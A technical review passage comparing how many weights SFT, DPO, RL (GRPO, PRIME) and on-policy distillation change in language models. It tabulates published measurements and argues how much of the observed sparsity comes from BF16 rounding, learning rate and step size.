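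Fine-tuning tended to change a smaller share of the weights in larger models of the same family. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights, and 4.8% in the version with 70 billion. But the training method alone doesn't reliably predict the share. DPO changed about 92% of the weights in Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, while SFT changed about 9% in a Qwen maths model trained on its own filtered answers.

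Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count on newer models in *The Path Not Taken*, using a BF16-aware rule. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.1% of its size, which for two BF16 numbers is the same as having equal stored values. SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RLVR left 36.3% to 91.7%. RLVR therefore still left more weights unchanged under the new rule, but several of the RL updates changed a much larger share of the weights than any that Mukherjee and colleagues found among their ten models.

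On-policy distillation gives the model a target at every token, as SFT does, but trains it on its own text, as RLVR does. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* examined seven distilled models and found that 64% to 83% of the weights stayed the same. This suggests that having a target at every token is not what makes SFT's updates dense.

Here are some of the measurements. "Fixed" means a tolerance of 0.00001, and "BF16 + fixed" means rounding both models to BF16 before applying that tolerance.

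| Training | Starting model → result | Weights unchanged | Rule | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base → Klear-Reasoner SFT | 0.6% | BF16-aware | Zhu and colleagues |
| SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base → UniReason SFT | 18.8% | BF16-aware | Zhu and colleagues |
| SFT | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → trained on DeepScaleR's answers | 26.6% | BF16 + fixed | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B SFT → DPO | 81.4% | Fixed | Mukherjee and colleagues |
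| KTO | Eurus 7B SFT → KTO | 96.0% | Fixed | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| GRPO | DeepSeek Math 7B Instruct → RL | 68.5% | Fixed | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| GRPO | DeepSeek V3 Base → R1-Zero | 86.0% | Fixed | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| GRPO | Qwen3-14B-Base → UniReason RL | 68.3% | BF16-aware | Zhu and colleagues |
| GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B → UloRL | 91.7% | BF16-aware | Zhu and colleagues |
| GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → DeepScaleR | 53.8% | BF16-aware | Zhu and colleagues |
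| GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → DeepScaleR | 77.9% | BF16 + fixed | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |
| REINFORCE++ | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → NV-ProRL-v2 | 36.3% | BF16-aware | Zhu and colleagues |
| GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → JustRL | 34.7% | BF16 + fixed | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |
| On-policy distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR as teacher | 83.0% | BF16 + fixed | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |
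| On-policy self-distillation | Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | BF16 + fixed | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |

The two results for DeepScaleR differ by 24 points, even though they compare the same pair of public models. The 0.1% rule gives the same result as testing for exact equality only if both models use BF16, and DeepScaleR's developers released it in a finer 32-bit format. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* rounds the weights to BF16 before comparing them, which erases the smallest changes. If Zhu and colleagues compared the released values directly, their rule would have counted some of those changes, which could explain the gap.

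### Were the runs comparable?

The SFT and RL runs being compared mostly weren't matched, because developers of released models choose their own data, learning rates and stopping points, and a researcher who downloads the results can't hold any of these fixed. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports that the SFT run that turned a Qwen maths model into R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B moved its weights by 11.9% of their original norm, while the RL run that then produced DeepScaleR moved them by 0.07%. Since the SFT run moved the weights 165 times as far, we would expect it to change more of them.

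The best-matched pair of models in the survey by Zhu and colleagues comes from the UniReason project, whose developers applied SFT and RL separately to the same Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Both runs used maths data and reached similar maths scores, but SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged. The gap is therefore not explained by a different starting point or by a difference in what the models learned about maths. The runs may still have differed in learning rate or number of steps.

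*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports a closer comparison for distillation. Two copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained on the same maths problems with DeepScaleR as the teacher. One copy learned to imitate answers that DeepScaleR had written in advance. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match DeepScaleR's probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation. They scored similarly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition (38.3% for imitation and 39.4% for on-policy distillation). Imitation left 26.6% of the weights unchanged, compared with 83.0% for on-policy distillation. But the imitation run used ten times the learning rate and made three passes through the data instead of one, and its update was 17 times as large.

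NV-ProRL-v2 had one of the densest RL updates, leaving only 36.3% of the weights unchanged. It comes from a project that trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 3,000 steps on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. Three RL models with the same starting point, each trained on maths or code alone, left between 45.5% and 53.8% unchanged. Long training or varied data may have reduced the sparsity. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps and left 86.0% unchanged. In a PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, sparsity fell early and then levelled off near 80%.

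The same method applied to the same starting model can change quite different numbers of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their own DPO version of the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model. Their version changed 36.7% of the weights, about twice as many as the released version did. The contrast between RL and SFT can also nearly disappear. JustRL, a GRPO model, kept 34.7% of its weights unchanged, and a model trained with SFT on JustRL's answers kept 29.0% unchanged.

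Across the 13 pairs of models in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, sparsity is closely related to the size of the update, whatever the training method, and larger updates leave fewer weights unchanged. Updates of 0.04% to 0.17% of the original norm left 64% to 88% of the weights unchanged. Updates of 0.5% to 0.8%, which include two SFT runs and JustRL, left 27% to 35% unchanged, and the 11.9% update left 3%. Much of the difference in sparsity between methods may therefore come from how far they moved the weights.

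### Changes in nearly every matrix

Mukherjee and colleagues looked at DPO and PRIME models layer by layer and found that the updates were spread across the model rather than confined to a few layers, where they would be easy to isolate. Nearly all the matrices had similar sparsity, in both the attention and feed-forward parts. The exception was layer normalisation, which rescales activations between the larger components and whose weights hardly changed. The on-policy distillation updates are also spread evenly.

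Final counts also leave out weights that changed during training but returned to their starting values. In the PRIME run, about 20% of the weights were different at the end, and another 8% had changed and then returned. The remaining 72% showed no change at any checkpoint, at least at the precision of the stored values.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates in four models and found averages of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. They take this to mean that RL changes few weights but still reaches almost every direction available to each matrix. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because scattered changes almost always produce a full-rank matrix. Rank counts every direction equally, so a matrix can have full rank even if most of the changes are tiny and have little effect.

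In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, the median distillation update also had full rank, but it was concentrated in a small number of directions. In the DeepScaleR comparison, the leading 16 directions in a typical matrix held 28.7% of the squared size of the update, against 15.3% for SFT. The stable rank, which weights directions by size, was 9 for distillation and 46 for SFT.

To test whether the leading directions account for the new ability, the same paper kept only the top 1% of directions in the update to each attention and feed-forward matrix, then scaled that part up to the size of the original update. The distilled model scored 41.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.4% for the full update and 29.2% before training. The SFT model fell from 38.3% to 1.7%. However, the intervention was harsher on the SFT model. Its update was already 17 times as large as the distilled model's, and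 because it was spread over more directions, the remaining part had to be scaled up more.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

If RL selects a particular set of weights in a given model, two separate runs should change many of the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues measure this with a one-sided overlap. For sets of changed weights I₁ and I₂,

o₁ = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁| and o₂ = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₂|

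Suppose that, out of 100 weights, the first run changes 20, the second changes 10, and 6 are in both sets. Then o₁ is 6/20, or 30%, and o₂ is 6/10, or 60%. If the second run had picked its weights at random, it would have included 10% of the first run's weights on average, so the chance level for o₁ is 10%. The chance level for o₂ is 20%.

Mukherjee and colleagues varied the random seed, then the data, then the seed, data and algorithm together:

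| What differed | Overlap o₁ (chance) | Overlap o₂ (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, DPO | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data, DPO | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm, DPO and PRIME | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

Every overlap is well above chance, but changing only the seed replaced about 40% of the changed weights, so the model alone doesn't determine which weights change. The last row can't be compared directly with the first two because it uses a different base model and sparser updates, which leave more room for overlap to exceed chance.

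Zhu and colleagues found something similar in five RL models with the same starting point but different data and algorithms. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either. In one middle layer, the overlap ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across seven matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for weights chosen at random with the same densities. The figures in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* show that the weights changed by on-policy distillation overlapped with those changed by RL about two to three times as much as expected by chance. Changing the teacher or the data gave results in the same range.

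The changed weights also form stripes, which Zhu and colleagues found by mapping how many of the five runs had changed each weight. The stripes run along rows in the query, key and value matrices, which prepare the information that passes between tokens, and along columns in the output matrix that follows them. Within a single run, the same rows and columns stood out at steps 240 and 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew.

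Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the pattern depends on how the base model arranges its weights. They rotated or reordered parts of two layers of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, without changing its outputs, and trained it with RL. In those two layers, the overlap between the positions of the weights changed in this run and in an ordinary run fell to chance, but it stayed high in the other layers. This confirms that the pattern comes from the model's weights and not from the data alone. The test shows little more than that, because a rotation changes the role of the weight at a given row and column, so a high overlap would have been hard to explain.

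### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO and PRIME training runs with every weight frozen except those the original run had changed. They marked each weight that differed between the starting and finished models, went back to the starting model, and trained again with the same data and settings. Before each step, they set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero.

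With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9% over five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for the full run. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on 500 maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The PRIME difference is 12 problems, so it may be noise. Freezing the unmarked weights did no measurable harm, which is good evidence that changing them in the full run was unnecessary.

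Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that the two procedures produce nearly the same model. In the PRIME experiment, 90.5% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, but about 80% of the weights matched automatically because they were frozen in one run and unchanged in the other. The 9.5% that did not match are nearly half of the weights that training could change.

With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched in both experiments. But that tolerance is too coarse to distinguish two RL runs very well, because RL changes are often smaller than it. In DeepScaleR, for example, the figures in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* imply that about three quarters of the changed weights moved by 0.0001 or less. It is safer to conclude that the restricted run found an equally good solution close to the first run's.

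Neither test score shows whether the choice of weights mattered, because a random set of the same size might have worked too. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* includes that control for on-policy distillation. Each figure below is the best score that a run reached during training:

| Weights allowed to change | AIME 2024 and 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Geometry problems, Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
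| All | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| Those the full run changed | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| A random set of the same size | 32.9% | 52.3% |

The selected weights did better than the random ones in both cases, and sets taken from an RL run generally did somewhat worse than those taken from distillation. Before training, the first model averaged about 26.8% on the two exams, so a random set of weights still gave roughly 70% of the improvement. The paper used only one random set per experiment, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The selected weights seem to help, but the model can learn most of the task without them.

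### Large weights, small weights and principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that the position of the changed weights relative to the base model's structure is more informative than their number. They compared singular values and principal directions before and after training in several models, including the UniReason pair. RL left the singular values nearly identical and turned the leading directions only slightly, while SFT changed both more. RL-trained agents for web research, shopping and software work showed the same small changes as the RL-trained maths models, and so did two models trained with DPO and SimPO.

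Zhu and colleagues define a matrix's "principal weights" by rebuilding the matrix from only its largest singular values and picking the positions with the largest entries in the result. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and it changed weights close to zero more often. The second tendency is partly due to rounding, because BF16 can record smaller changes to smaller weights.

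*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* measures these patterns in models with the same starting point. One mask contains the top 10% of principal weights and the other contains the smallest 10% of weights, so the chance level is 10% in both columns. "Drift" is the relative change in the singular values.

| Training | Changed weights that are principal | Changed weights that are among the smallest | Drift |
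|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 8.8% | 11.8% | 0.00018 |
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 5.3% | 29.7% | 0.00002 |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 5.0% | 36.7% | 0.00001 |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 8.5% | 12.2% | 0.00014 |
| RL (JustRL) | 8.4% | 14.4% | 0.00204 |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 5.8% | 22.6% | 0.00004 |

DeepScaleR fits Zhu and colleagues' description, but JustRL does not. JustRL's changed weights were distributed much like those of the SFT models, and its singular values drifted about 14 times as much as those of the model trained by SFT on JustRL's answers. RL therefore commonly avoids changing the principal weights, but not always.

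The table also doesn't support the claim by Zhu and colleagues that SFT "targets" principal weights, since both SFT runs changed them slightly less often than expected by chance. This is partly because the updates are dense. If training changes every weight, any mask that covers 10% of the matrix will contain exactly 10% of the changed weights, so a very dense update can hardly show a preference. Testing whether SFT favours principal weights would require measuring how far it moves them, not just whether it does.

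### How many output tokens change

Changing a fifth of the weights in every matrix affects the calculation of every token, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measured how often it does. The team studied a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and two versions of it trained with RL. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO with fairly tight limits on each step, and the other used DAPO, a variant with looser limits and no KL penalty. Each RL model wrote answers to AIME problems. The team ran that text through both the RL model and the base model and compared their next-token probabilities at every position.

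They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. It averages the two distributions to get M, and then takes

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The divergence is zero for identical distributions and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 50% and a single alternative gains the difference, the divergence is about 0.10. The team calls positions above that level highly divergent.

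Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. At many of these positions, such as the digits and operators in the middle of a calculation, both models were already confident and there was little room for disagreement, so some agreement would appear after any kind of fine-tuning. But an SFT version of the same base model diverged at many more positions, spread over the whole answer. In the RL models, divergence was highest on average near the beginning and rose slightly again towards the end.

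At positions where the RL models diverged sharply from the base model, their most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

To test whether these few positions matter, the team had one model write an answer and let the other choose individual tokens. In the forward test, the base model wrote, and the RL model chose the token wherever the two diverged beyond a threshold. The reverse test swapped the two models' roles. The counts below exclude tokens on which both models would have agreed.

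| RL model and exam | Test | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's advantage, or to remove that advantage from SimpleRL. On the 2025 exam, replacing 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's score from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token was decisive.

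The forward test is the more informative of the two, because 38 tokens probably couldn't rescue an answer unless the base model could already do most of the remaining work. It is less surprising that 29 tokens from a weaker model can spoil a long solution, since one bad step can be enough, particularly where the models disagree most. Still, the RL model had to read the whole answer as it developed to choose those 38 tokens, so the ability doesn't consist of 38 separable corrections.

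### Changes in the activations

Sparse changes in outputs might come with either large or minimal changes inside the model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, DPO and GRPO versions of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model and asked how much of the difference between them would also appear between two runs of the same method.

They ran each model on 500 passages of general text and used sparse autoencoders, built for the base model, to list the active features in layers 14 and 22. For every pair of features with one from each layer, they multiplied the activation strengths and averaged the product over the passages. They kept the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their lists, so it is zero if the lists are the same.

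| Training | Distance from base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, all weights, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT is the only method whose distance from the base model clearly exceeds the distance between its own repeated runs. The result also held for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. However, four repeated runs can't give strong statistical evidence, no matter how large the effect is. If the base model were no different from another run, it would still have a one in five chance of being the odd one out. Chen and colleagues later did 20 SFT runs, and the distance from the base model exceeded the distance between runs in all of them, which lowers that chance to one in 21.

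The experiment did not detect a change from GRPO, but this does not show that there was none. The GRPO models ended up as far from the base model as the DPO models did. They also ended up equally far from one another, and that variation could hide a shift they all shared. GRPO did improve the model's accuracy at calling software functions on 100 held-out examples.

The three methods differed in more than their objectives. SFT used LoRA on the attention matrices and 900 examples of function calls, while GRPO trained every weight for several times as many steps. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate. SFT moved the activations further than GRPO despite having far fewer trainable parameters, so the number of trainable parameters alone can't explain the difference. The comparison can't show what happens in long RL runs on maths, and the passages of general text might miss changes that appear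 only when the model calls functions.

Chen and colleagues do not infer a new mechanism from the distances, because two features can become less active together without any change in how one influences the other. Disrupting the features distinctive of the SFT model's list changed its outputs 12 times as much on average as disrupting comparable random features. But when they tested whether those features had become more important in the SFT model than in the base model, the result was in the opposite direction at two of the three list sizes, and the test failed a quality check at the third.

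They also measured the public versions of Tulu 3, a Llama model that went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. The SFT stage moved the activations by 0.33, the DPO stage by 0.20, and the RL stage by 0.04 or 0.09, depending on the algorithm. Only one model per stage is public, so we can't tell how much these figures would vary between runs. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO stage left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, and it still moved the activations more than half as far as SFT did.

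## How much of the measured sparsity comes from number format and step size?

Models with smaller updates tend to keep more of their weights unchanged, whatever the training method. This is partly because computers store weights with limited precision, so a change can be too small to alter the stored number. RL usually takes smaller steps than SFT, so rounding could hide more of its changes. Researchers disagree about whether rounding and small steps explain most of the sparsity, or whether RL also concentrates its changes in particular weights.

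### How a small change disappears

Most large-model training uses mixed precision. The training software keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits, and makes a BF16 copy for the model's calculations. Each training step has four stages:

1. The model processes a batch with its BF16 weights, and the software computes a gradient for each weight.
2. Adam updates two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares. The size of the step is the learning rate × |m| / √v, apart from small corrections.
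3. The software applies the step to the FP32 master weight.
4. It rounds the master weight to the nearest BF16 value, which the model uses in the next step.

If a weight has the same gradient at every step, |m| equals √v, and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate, whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.00001. If the gradients vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, |m| / √v is roughly |μ| / √(μ² + σ²), which is below 1. The learning rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of a large but ordinary step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that a step can't exceed ten times the learning rate with Adam's usual settings. In the same paper, an artificial series of gradients designed to produce large steps reached only 6.6 times the learning rate.

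Small steps disappear in the rounding. BF16's 7 fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighbouring values are 2^(e−7) apart. A master weight that starts exactly on one of these values has to move half that distance before it rounds to the next one:

distance needed = 2^(e−8) ≤ |w| / 256

The inequality holds because |w| is at least 2^e. As a rough rule, a weight must move by about |w|/256, or 0.4% of its size, before its stored value changes. Weights just below a power of two need to move only half that far.

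For a weight of 0.02 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the weight's BF16 value changes only after about 26 full-sized steps in one direction. A single step is enough only for weights smaller than 256 × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.00077.

The number of steps depends on where the master weight lies between two BF16 values. Near 0.02, these values are 0.000122 apart, and the closest one is about 0.0200195. A master weight of exactly 0.02 must move 14 full steps down or 27 up to change its stored value. If it has already drifted to the edge of its rounding interval, one step is enough.

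Pure BF16 training keeps no master copy. The software adds each step directly to a BF16 weight and rounds the result, so steps too small to change the weight are lost and never accumulate. At this learning rate, a weight of 0.02 could never change, because even a step of ten times the learning rate would be lost to rounding.

### Nearly every weight has a gradient

Miahi and Belilovsky studied these effects because RL systems often generate text on one set of computers and train on another, and sending only the changed weights between them would save a lot of bandwidth. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on maths problems, using GRPO for 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but 98.9% to 99.4% of the weights kept the same BF16 value, depending on the model.

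This is strong evidence against the idea that RL leaves weights unchanged because it gives them no gradient. But even a gradient of 10⁻¹² counts as non-zero, so the gradients could still be concentrated in a few weights, as Song and colleagues found in RoBERTa. Adam's rescaling makes the size of a gradient matter much less, though.

The sizes of the weights fit the rounding explanation. In all five models, about 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than 0.00077, so one ordinary step would rarely change their stored values. Miahi and Belilovsky also trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with FP32 master weights, and each step still left at least 99.4% of its BF16 values unchanged.

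That last figure is higher than rounding alone would predict if every step were full-sized. The model's median weight is about 0.018. If master weights were spread evenly across their rounding intervals, a step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would push about 2.5% of weights of that size over a boundary, and more of the smaller ones, but fewer than 0.6% of all weights changed. Many steps were probably much smaller than the learning rate because the gradients kept changing sign. Another likely reason is that a model released in BF16 starts with every master weight in the middle of its interval. Miahi and Belilovsky suggest both effects contribute, but they did not measure Adam's ratio during training.

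### Changing the learning rate and the optimiser

If rounding hides small steps, larger steps should reveal more changes. Miahi and Belilovsky varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and sparsity fell steadily as the rate rose. The effect was larger when they compared weights 32 steps apart, but even then more than 97% were unchanged at the highest rate. Rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made RL training unstable, so BF16 hides most single steps at the learning rates where RL works well.

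Over the first 20 steps of training, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value, and the share of weights unchanged per step fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. The share then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps, although the learning rate stayed the same. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages settling. Sparsity therefore depends on how gradients change over time as well as on the learning rate.

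Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate and reported that most of the sparsity disappeared. The effect was much larger than in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiment, where the comparisons covered at most 32 steps. Small changes have longer to add up over a whole run, so a higher rate can make far more of them visible.

Even with the same RL objective, sparsity can vary widely with the optimiser. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compares RL runs using AdamW, a common version of Adam, with runs using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is just the learning rate times the gradient. SGD changed far fewer weights. Its updates stayed very sparse when momentum, which averages recent gradients, was added. RMSProp, which rescales steps much as Adam does, produced much denser updates. According to the paper, rescaling enlarges steps that rounding would otherwise remove.

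Training on answers from older versions of the model had less effect. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained a model on answers from a version of itself up to 32 steps out of date, the share of weights unchanged per step fell only from about 99.4% to 98.7%. Per-step sparsity evidently doesn't require strictly on-policy data. But answers 32 steps old probably still resemble what the model would write now, so this result may not extend to the human-written or teacher-written text common in SFT.

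### The same update in four formats

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (*SparseRL-Sync*, 2026) measured how the number of changed weights depends on the format. They trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO and compared its weights before and after each synchronisation, when the trainer sends new weights to the computers that generate text.

| Format | Fraction bits | Weights changed per synchronisation |
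|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The same training run is almost completely dense in FP32 and almost completely sparse in FP8. Hu and colleagues tried five RL setups, including one that trained the model as an agent, and the sparsity measured in each of BF16 and FP32 varied little between setups. In four models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, about 98% or more of the BF16 values were unchanged from the first synchronisation onwards.

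The changes were also widely scattered. At a typical synchronisation, only 5% to 6% of the weight matrices had no changed entries. In the 30-billion-weight model, 98% of the expert matrices changed at every one of ten synchronisations, even though each token passes through only a few of the model's many "expert" components.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found sparse updates when training in BF16. When they repeated the training in FP32, the models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. Unlike ordinary mixed-precision training, the FP32 runs used FP32 for all calculations and stored weights.

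For weights near 0.02, neighbouring FP32 values are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ crosses about 1,600 of them. If only exact matches count as unchanged, almost any FP32 update will look dense, even if most of its changes are trivial. The FP32 experiment still shows that Shenfeld and colleagues' models could perform equally well with a sparse or a dense update, so sparsity was not necessary for their performance.

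Changes that rounding hides can still matter once they accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this with four trainers that worked separately and shared their changes every few steps. In one version, each trainer sent only changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight and saved the rest for the next round. These runs sometimes learned more slowly at first, which Miahi and Belilovsky attribute to changes not yet sent. By the end, these runs matched runs that shared every change, within the variation between random seeds.

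### One step compared with a whole run

A figure of 99% per step can't be compared directly with the 36% to 92% that Zhu and colleagues found for whole RLVR runs. They compared the first and last checkpoints, so their figures include changes that took hundreds or thousands of steps to become visible. *Sparsity Curse* reports that whole-run sparsity gradually falls as PPO training of a 1-billion-weight model continues.

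Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in the share of BF16 weights that changed at each synchronisation, which fell from about 0.75% to below 0.56% in the first eight steps. The two results are compatible, because fewer weights can change at each step while the total number of changed weights keeps growing.

The total number of changed weights grows slowly if the same weights keep changing. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed at an earlier step. If the changes had fallen on random weights at each step, the figure would have been around 6%.

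Rounding explains per-step sparsity better than it explains whole-run sparsity. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 400 full steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.0012, enough to change the stored value of any weight smaller than about 0.3. In the models Miahi and Belilovsky studied, at least 95% of the weights were smaller than 0.06. So with FP32 master weights, consistent full-sized steps would have changed nearly every weight by the end of the run.

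Steps that keep changing direction have a much smaller effect. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the typical net movement after 400 steps would be √400 × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00006. A weight of 0.02 in the middle of its rounding interval must move about that far to reach the edge. In long mixed-precision runs, the consistency of a weight's steps matters as much as their size. Consistency matters much less in pure BF16 training, because the small steps never accumulate.

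### Is the sparsity an artefact?

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that sparsity is "intrinsic to RL training" because they found it across different RL algorithms and model families. But if most of those runs used both small learning rates and BF16, their agreement can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of those settings. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity mainly to rounding and small learning rates, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to BF16 in their own experiments.

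Zhu and colleagues agree that the sparsity figure is superficial, but they argue that rounding reveals a stable bias toward certain weights. In their account, RL makes larger or more consistent changes to some parts of a model, and rounding hides the weak changes elsewhere. They say this bias comes from the pretrained model and would still exist in FP32, where every weight changes but some more than others.

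Their main argument against a purely numerical explanation is that their training software keeps Adam's running averages and gradient sums in FP32. This helps only if the software also keeps FP32 master weights, since otherwise the weight update can still round the step away. With master weights, the argument has some force, because small steps add up and a weight that never visibly changes must have had steps that were very small, few or inconsistent.

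The measured sparsity doesn't show that RL selectively updates particular weights. In one of Zhu and colleagues' setups, training ran for 320 steps of four updates each at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If each update moved a weight by 10⁻⁶ in a random direction, the weight would typically move 0.000036 over the run. A weight of 0.02 that starts in the middle of its rounding interval has to move 0.000061 before its stored value changes, so most weights of this size would look unchanged even if training treated them all alike.

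Separate runs from the same model tend to change the same weights, which is the better evidence that training favors particular weights. But rounding would also produce some of this overlap, because small updates are more likely to survive rounding when the weight is small, and every run from the same model starts with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues compared the overlap with random sets of weights of the same density, which doesn't control for weight size.

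Their rotation experiment has a similar problem. Rotating a layer also changes which positions hold small weights, so rounding alone could explain why the overlap fell to chance in the rotated layers. Rounding could also explain the finding that RL tends to avoid principal weights, because these weights are often large. When Zhu and colleagues removed the smallest weights from the principal set, RL's changes overlapped even less with the remaining ones, as we would expect from rounding.

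The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found are harder to assess. They could come from gradients that consistently point one way, rows of unusually small weights, or both. A direct test would be to take weights of nearly equal size, such as all those in a layer between 0.0200 and 0.0202, and check whether two runs with different data tend to change the same ones. If they do, weight size can't be the reason. One could also rank the weights by how far their FP32 values moved, which would avoid BF16 rounding.

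Rounding and small steps clearly explain why counts of changed weights differ so much between formats, why higher learning rates reduce sparsity, and why small weights change more often. A real bias toward updating certain weights would help explain why changes recur in the same places, but the published overlaps don't show how much of that recurrence remains after accounting for weight size.

### A fair comparison of SFT and RL

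The models in the original comparison were trained with very different learning rates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the rates that developers reported for the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper. The last column below applies the |w|/256 rule to a weight of 0.02.

| Model | Training | Learning rate | Full steps needed for a visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 7B | SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
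| Tulu 3 8B | SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| Tulu 3 70B | SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 39 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | RL (PPO) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 78 |
| Eurus-2 7B | RL (PRIME) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 156 |

The SFT learning rate for Eurus-2 was 40 times the RL rate, so SFT would probably have produced the denser update even if the training objective made no difference. But the large Tulu model's SFT rate was only twice its PPO rate, and lower than the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's RL experiments, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found dense updates in all the SFT models they examined. Learning rate alone therefore can't explain every dense SFT update. The number of steps or the consistency of the gradients must also contribute.

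A fair test would start SFT and RL from the same checkpoint and train both on the same prompts with FP32 master weights. The runs would share optimiser settings, learning-rate schedule, gradient clipping and number of updates. The test would run both methods at several learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, where RL is stable, because a single rate that suits RL may be too low for SFT to learn much. It would use several random seeds at each rate.

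Researchers would then compare the methods after equal numbers of updates and, separately, at equal scores on the new task. They would count how many BF16 weights changed at each step and over the whole run, and measure how far the FP32 master weights moved. A few runs in pure BF16 would show how much of the sparsity comes from permanently losing small steps.

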